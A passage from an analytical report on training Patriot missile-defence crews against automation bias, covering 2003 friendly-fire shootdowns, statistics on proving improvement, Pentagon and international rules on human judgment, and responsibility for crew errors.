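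The next release, PDB-8.1, went through its operational test, which included flights, simulated battles and cyberattacks, between June 2022 and October 2023. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists the test and refers readers to a classified assessment for more detail.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also gives no verdict on how well the Army trains the operators of Patriot's replacements, the new IBCS command system and LTAMDS radar. The entry on IBCS describes an operational test that began in June 2025 and that the Army expected to finish in early 2026. Problems with the simulations had delayed the test. The entry on LTAMDS calls the radar "not currently suitable" because of poor reliability, slow set-up and problems with transport and harsh environments.

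The lack of recent criticism is therefore weak evidence of improvement. DOT&E may have found that training was now adequate, or it may have put its findings in the classified reports. In the introduction to the 2026 report, the office stresses the need to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, so it is still interested in them.

### The combat record since 2003

Patriot has seen far more combat in recent years than it did in 2003. Ukrainian crews have used it against Russian missiles and aircraft since 2023. On 23 June 2025, American and Qatari crews stopped nearly all the ballistic missiles Iran fired at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. The US Army's air defenders then shot down many more missiles and drones in the conflict with Iran, though not necessarily all with Patriot.

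This record suggests that crews can operate the system under attack and keep doing so for months. It does not show that the reforms fixed what went wrong in 2003, because crews were already good at stopping missiles then. They were bad at recognising false labels, which a count of destroyed missiles does not measure.

The attack on Al Udeid was also a fairly easy test of telling friend from foe. Qatar had closed its airspace beforehand, so crews had fewer aircraft to confuse with missiles. A crew that trusts the system every time it labels something a missile will do very well in such conditions.

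Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot during a Russian missile and drone attack on 26 August 2024, and a member of the Ukrainian parliament said that a Patriot had shot it down. If she was right, the crew was Ukrainian. The incident would then be a reason to examine the shortened course that Ukrainians took and how their air force and air defences coordinated, but it would be weak evidence about how the US Army trains its own soldiers.

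The other report concerns friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026. It is evidence against the Army's reforms only if the weapon was a Patriot and the crew was American. Kuwait has its own Patriots, so identifying the weapon as a Patriot would not establish whose training was at fault. The US Navy's loss of an F/A-18 to fire from the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024 is not evidence about Patriot crews either.

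### How many safe flights would show an improvement

If US Patriot crews have shot down no friendly aircraft since 2003, how long would such a record have to be to show that the risk had fallen?

In 2003 crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. If the risk stayed the same, the chance of no shootdowns in n comparable sorties would be about

e^(−n/20,500).

This falls to 5 percent when

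n = 20,500 × ln 20 ≈ 20,500 × 3 = 61,500.

Showing an improvement at 95 percent confidence would take about 61,500 comparable sorties without a shootdown, one and a half times as many as coalition aircraft flew in the 2003 campaign.

Even this is too generous, because it treats the 2003 rate as exactly known when it rests on just two events. The true risk could have been a good deal lower, and the coalition unlucky. One way to allow for this is to suppose that the risk never changed and ask how likely it is that both shootdowns would fall in the first 41,000 sorties and none in the next n. The chance is

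(41,000 / (41,000 + n))²,

which falls to 5 percent only when n reaches about 142,000.

Reforms that halved the risk would also probably look like a failure by this test. They would still leave an expected 1.5 shootdowns in 61,500 sorties and a 78 percent chance of at least one.

The sorties must also be comparable, which means the aircraft must fly near Patriot batteries that are ready to fire and whose crews expect missiles. This excludes flights in peacetime or far from any battery.

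### Why a clean record would not prove better training

The 1991 Gulf War shows how misleading a clean record can be. Coalition aircraft flew more than 100,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down no coalition aircraft. At the 2003 rate, the chance of no such shootdowns would have been less than 1 percent. By the arithmetic above, Patriot was clearly safer in 1991 than in 2003, even though crews in 1991 used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles.

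Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, when the system misclassified or misidentified tracks in automatic mode. Nobody died in these incidents, and the Army took the war as proof that it could rely on that mode. The crews of 1991 may also have been better than those of 2003, since Hawley says the Army reduced crews' experience and training between the two wars. The software and the pattern of flights differed too. Nobody can tell these causes apart using only the number of shootdowns.

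The same problem affects any comparison between 2003 and today. Suppose that in 2003 the software gave one friendly sortie in 10,000 a hostile label, and that crews fired at half of the aircraft it mislabelled. That makes one shootdown in 20,000 sorties. Now suppose that better IFF and software halve the number of false labels, and that a commander who must approve each shot stops four out of five mistaken requests. The risk becomes

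1/20,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/200,000.

In an invented example, the risk has fallen by 90 percent, but crews are as likely as before to believe a false label. There would then be a 74 percent chance of no shootdowns in 61,500 sorties, and an army might easily credit its training for the result.

The safeguards as a whole can reasonably be said to have worked. But this matters less for a battery that loses contact with its headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado nearly did. If such a battery has permission to fire in self-defence, the commander's check disappears and the risk rises fivefold, to one in 40,000. Safety then depends heavily on the crew's skill, which the clean record does not measure.

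### What simulated battles could show, and what is secret

Simulated battles could show whether the reforms worked much sooner than a war would. Suppose crews with the old training fire at half of all false missile tracks, and testers present 20 such tracks, without warning, to crews with the new training. If the new crews were no better, the chance that they would fire at five or fewer is about 2 percent. Twenty well-designed trials could therefore provide stronger evidence than 61,500 sorties, as long as a different crew faced each track and the testers knew how often crews with the old training fired at false tracks.

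The Pentagon has the equipment to put Patriot crews through simulated full-scale combat. DOT&E describes using digital tools to feed such scenes into live batteries during operational testing, with soldiers at the controls. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether the scenes included false tracks or friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

Much of the detail is in classified reports. These include the Defense Science Board's full study of the 2003 war and DOT&E's reports on PDB-7 (April 2013), PDB-8 (April 2018), IBCS (March 2023) and LTAMDS (April 2025). DOT&E also planned a classified assessment of the wider missile defence system for February 2024. Some of these reports may record how often crews fired at the wrong target, which scenarios caused the mistakes and whether the rate fell from one release to the next.

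The Army has good reason to keep such figures secret. An enemy who knew which false tracks fooled Patriot crews could try to create them, or could disguise a missile as something crews had learned to ignore. But the Army could probably publish less sensitive information, such as how many hours crews train, how long they stay together and whether their scores on unannounced problems are rising.

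## Training requirements in policy and responsibility for crew errors

The Army kept deploying certified Patriot crews for years while the Pentagon's testers judged the training inadequate. Pentagon policy allowed this because it requires the armed services to train operators but doesn't define how proficient they must be. The lack of a standard also makes it hard to decide who is at fault when a certified crew shoots down a friendly aircraft.

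### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers both weapons that can fire by themselves and weapons that wait for an operator. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required another update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. In late July the website Just Security described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

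The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires the services to design automated air defence systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must certify that operators have been trained to do so, and periodically review that training so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

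The directive does not mention automation bias or set a measurable standard of competence. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides.

For some autonomous weapons, the directive comes close to requiring proof that training works. Before such a weapon enters service, three senior officials must verify that its training, displays and procedures have "been demonstrated" to let operators exercise appropriate judgment. But this review does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot guarding an air base and Aegis guarding a ship would normally be exempt, so their crews need only a certificate that they have had training.

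The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of a weapon system's failure. The services must therefore reduce crew errors as well as software errors, but only to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify. DOT&E evaluates whether tests give enough confidence that failures are rare, but the directive does not require a service to hold back crews when DOT&E finds their training inadequate. After a software change, the directive requires appropriate retesting of the system but not recertification of the crews.

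Proposals from 2026 would add little on this point. The White House memorandum also ordered a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and cannot do, but it includes no test of whether they can supervise a weapon. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, but none of his six questions concerned operator training.

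### British, NATO and international texts

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not define how much understanding is enough or require states to test for it.

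Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for suitably trained and competent people but gives no measure of competence. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording that allies use for human control. British rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but neither phrase specifies what a crew must be able to do.

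Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, give operators appropriate training and instructions. The clause doesn't mention automation bias, set a standard for the training or require proof of it. In September 2025, 42 states told the group they wanted "meaningful human control", a more demanding phrase whose meaning is still disputed.

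A Patriot crew could pass Table VIII without ever having seen a false missile track. The Army could then truthfully certify that the crew has had training, as the directive requires. Showing that the crew understands the system's limits would be much harder, because the test need not include any wrong labels. For the same reason, the certificate could not show that training had reduced automation bias, which is the declaration's aim.

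A rule that required proof would have to specify a test. For example, it might set the share of unannounced wrong labels that crews must catch and require a retest after each major software release. None of these texts seems to be that specific. Governments have some reason to avoid such detail, since one directive covers weapons as different as Patriot and small drones. But the Pentagon could require each service to set its own standard.

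### What "positive human control" means

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the law had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot for roughly 20 years, but that nobody had ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how engineers designed the systems or how units used them. Officials were confident they met it even when control meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

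Hawley also argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Suppose Patriot's software wrongly labels ten friendly aircraft as hostile. In automatic mode, the system fires at all ten if nobody intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, the result is the same if the crew approves every recommendation. A crew that catches four of the errors fires at six aircraft, so a crew's control over the outcome is a matter of degree.

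Hawley's claim is too strong if it means that people have no influence. Even a passive crew has entered the airspace orders, and its commanders have chosen where to put the battery and which mode to use. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives such decisions considerable weight, explaining that human judgment under the directive requires broader involvement in how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control or a person in the loop. A crew that approves everything might therefore satisfy the directive but fail Hawley's test.

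Bode and Watts think this broader involvement is not enough. They consider control at the moment of use decisive, because earlier decisions cannot determine whether a particular target is the right one. On 2 April 2003, people had already chosen the batteries' positions and operating mode, but someone still had to recognise that the missile on the screen was false.

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators be able to understand and scrutinise each targeting decision. This would turn a training requirement into a limit on design, because a state could not lawfully use a weapon in a way that left even the best-trained crew too little time to scrutinise a target.

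Switching off air defences because the operators cannot examine every target could have serious consequences in a saturation attack, for which even Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation. A government under such an attack is unlikely to do it.

The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. By that definition, a Patriot crew with a switch for aborting missiles appears to have control. But the crew must recognise an error to use the switch in time, and the definition does not cover recognising errors.

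### The recommended reprimand

In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director, whose order to ready the launchers had caused two interceptors to launch. Such a reprimand is an administrative penalty, not a criminal one, but it can end an officer's career. According to Hawley, the board faulted the director for failing to stop the engagement after the launch. The board believed there was enough evidence by then to abort the missiles.

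There is a serious case for holding the director responsible. The director gave the order, and someone in charge of several batteries ought to know whether readying a launcher will fire it. Central Command found that the crew in the van had violated procedures. Alpha's officers, who presumably had similar training, checked the second jet's flight data and did not fire. Excusing every mistake by a trained crew would also give officers less reason to prepare for the job.

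Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning obvious hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as easier to foresee once it is known. The board knew that the target had been a friendly aircraft, but the director had only seconds to work this out, amid intelligence warnings of chemical attacks and with several displays that seemed to agree. Hawley added that the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been trained to do, and that their commanders and the wider Patriot community had encouraged the same trust in the system.

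This defence excuses the trust in the display better than it excuses the order to ready the launchers. Pre-war training taught crews to believe the software, but it probably did not teach the director to ready the launchers without checking the mode. Commanders had started keeping launchers on standby only after the Tornado shootdown ten days earlier, so the director was probably using a new procedure with little or no practice. If so, whoever introduced the procedure was responsible for making sure every tactical director knew what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

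The system's design also contributed to the error. The U.S. Department of Defense now requires displays to show clearly which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. A warning that the next order would launch a missile might have corrected the director's mistake in time.

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in organisations, recommended a "substitution test". The investigator asks whether other people with the same training and experience would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If they probably would not have, punishing the individual achieves little. The test gives a mixed result for the F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and in the control van all became confident that the missile was real, which supports the director. Alpha held back, which counts against the director, but Alpha had more time. The Army could have run the test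 properly by putting 20 other tactical directors through a simulation of that night without telling them what the target was.

### The commander and the Army

Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their units do or fail to do. A commander who certifies a crew can watch it train, delay its certificate, or add practice beyond the required tables. Blaming commanders therefore makes most sense when they knew of a weakness and ignored it.

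The commanders in Kuwait knew about the false missile tracks but could not reproduce them for practice. A commander who honestly applies the Army's standard, with the equipment the Army provides, has a good defence if the standard proves too low. The legal doctrine of command responsibility does not normally apply, because it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft is not normally a crime of that kind.

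The case against the Army as an institution is stronger, because a tactical director could do little about what the Army did or failed to do. The Army set the certification standard, cut crews' training and experience after 1991, and told crews to trust a system whose faults its testers had seen. Hawley writes that the Army did not act on the research, on its own experience in the 1991 war, or on later operational tests in which similar incidents had occurred.

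Bode and Watts reach a similar view of air defence operators in general. In a report on failures of four air defence systems, including Patriot and the Aegis system on the Vincennes, they conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles" and that operators are, unintentionally, "set up to fail". They argue that this arrangement becomes more normal each time armed forces accept it. Because they chose cases that had ended in disaster, their evidence shows how supervision breaks down, but not how often operators catch a mistake that nobody outside the unit hears about.

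The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position in such accidents a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they had little real control over, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. The term fits the recommended reprimand fairly well, although the Army board also criticised the training and the system.

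Blaming an institution has practical effect only if the blame reaches identifiable decisions, because nobody can reprimand an institution and each official can point to another. Someone approved the standard for Table VIII, and in 2014 managers accepted the risk of leaving the training unimproved. Investigators could ask what those people knew and what a better choice would have required, as they do with the person at the console. They need not blame only one party. The director could be at fault for not checking the mode, while the Army bore the greater responsibility for making that mistake so easy and so deadly.

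### Whether any training is enough

How much blame an operator deserves depends partly on whether good training could have made them reliable. Supporters of training can cite crews that caught errors in 2003 and experiments in which practice with failures helped people notice later ones. Hawley recommends years of hands-on work on "tough cases" that challenge a crew's understanding of the system.

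Yet Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for near-autonomous operations. He expects errors like those of 2003 to remain possible and calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will eventually produce through unexpected interactions. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias supports this expectation.

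A calculation shows how far apart the two views really are. Suppose that the software wrongly labels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as hostile. In 41,000 sorties, about as many as in the 2003 war, it would make 4.1 such errors on average. If a crew catches a share c of them, the chance of at least one shootdown is about

1 − e^(−4.1 × (1 − c)).

| Share of errors that crews catch | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
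|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.05 | 87% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.41 | 34% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |

The error rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that every uncaught error leads to a shootdown. On these figures, training that raises the share of errors crews catch from 50 to 90 percent prevents four out of five shootdowns. That makes the training worth doing, but it still leaves a one-in-three chance of killing a friendly aircrew during the war. To reduce that chance to 4 percent through training alone, crews would have to catch 99 percent of errors, far more than people caught in the published experiments.

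Engineers could reach the same 4 percent by making the software's errors ten times rarer, if crews still caught 90 percent of them. But rarer errors are harder to catch, so crews would need regular practice just to keep catching 90 percent.
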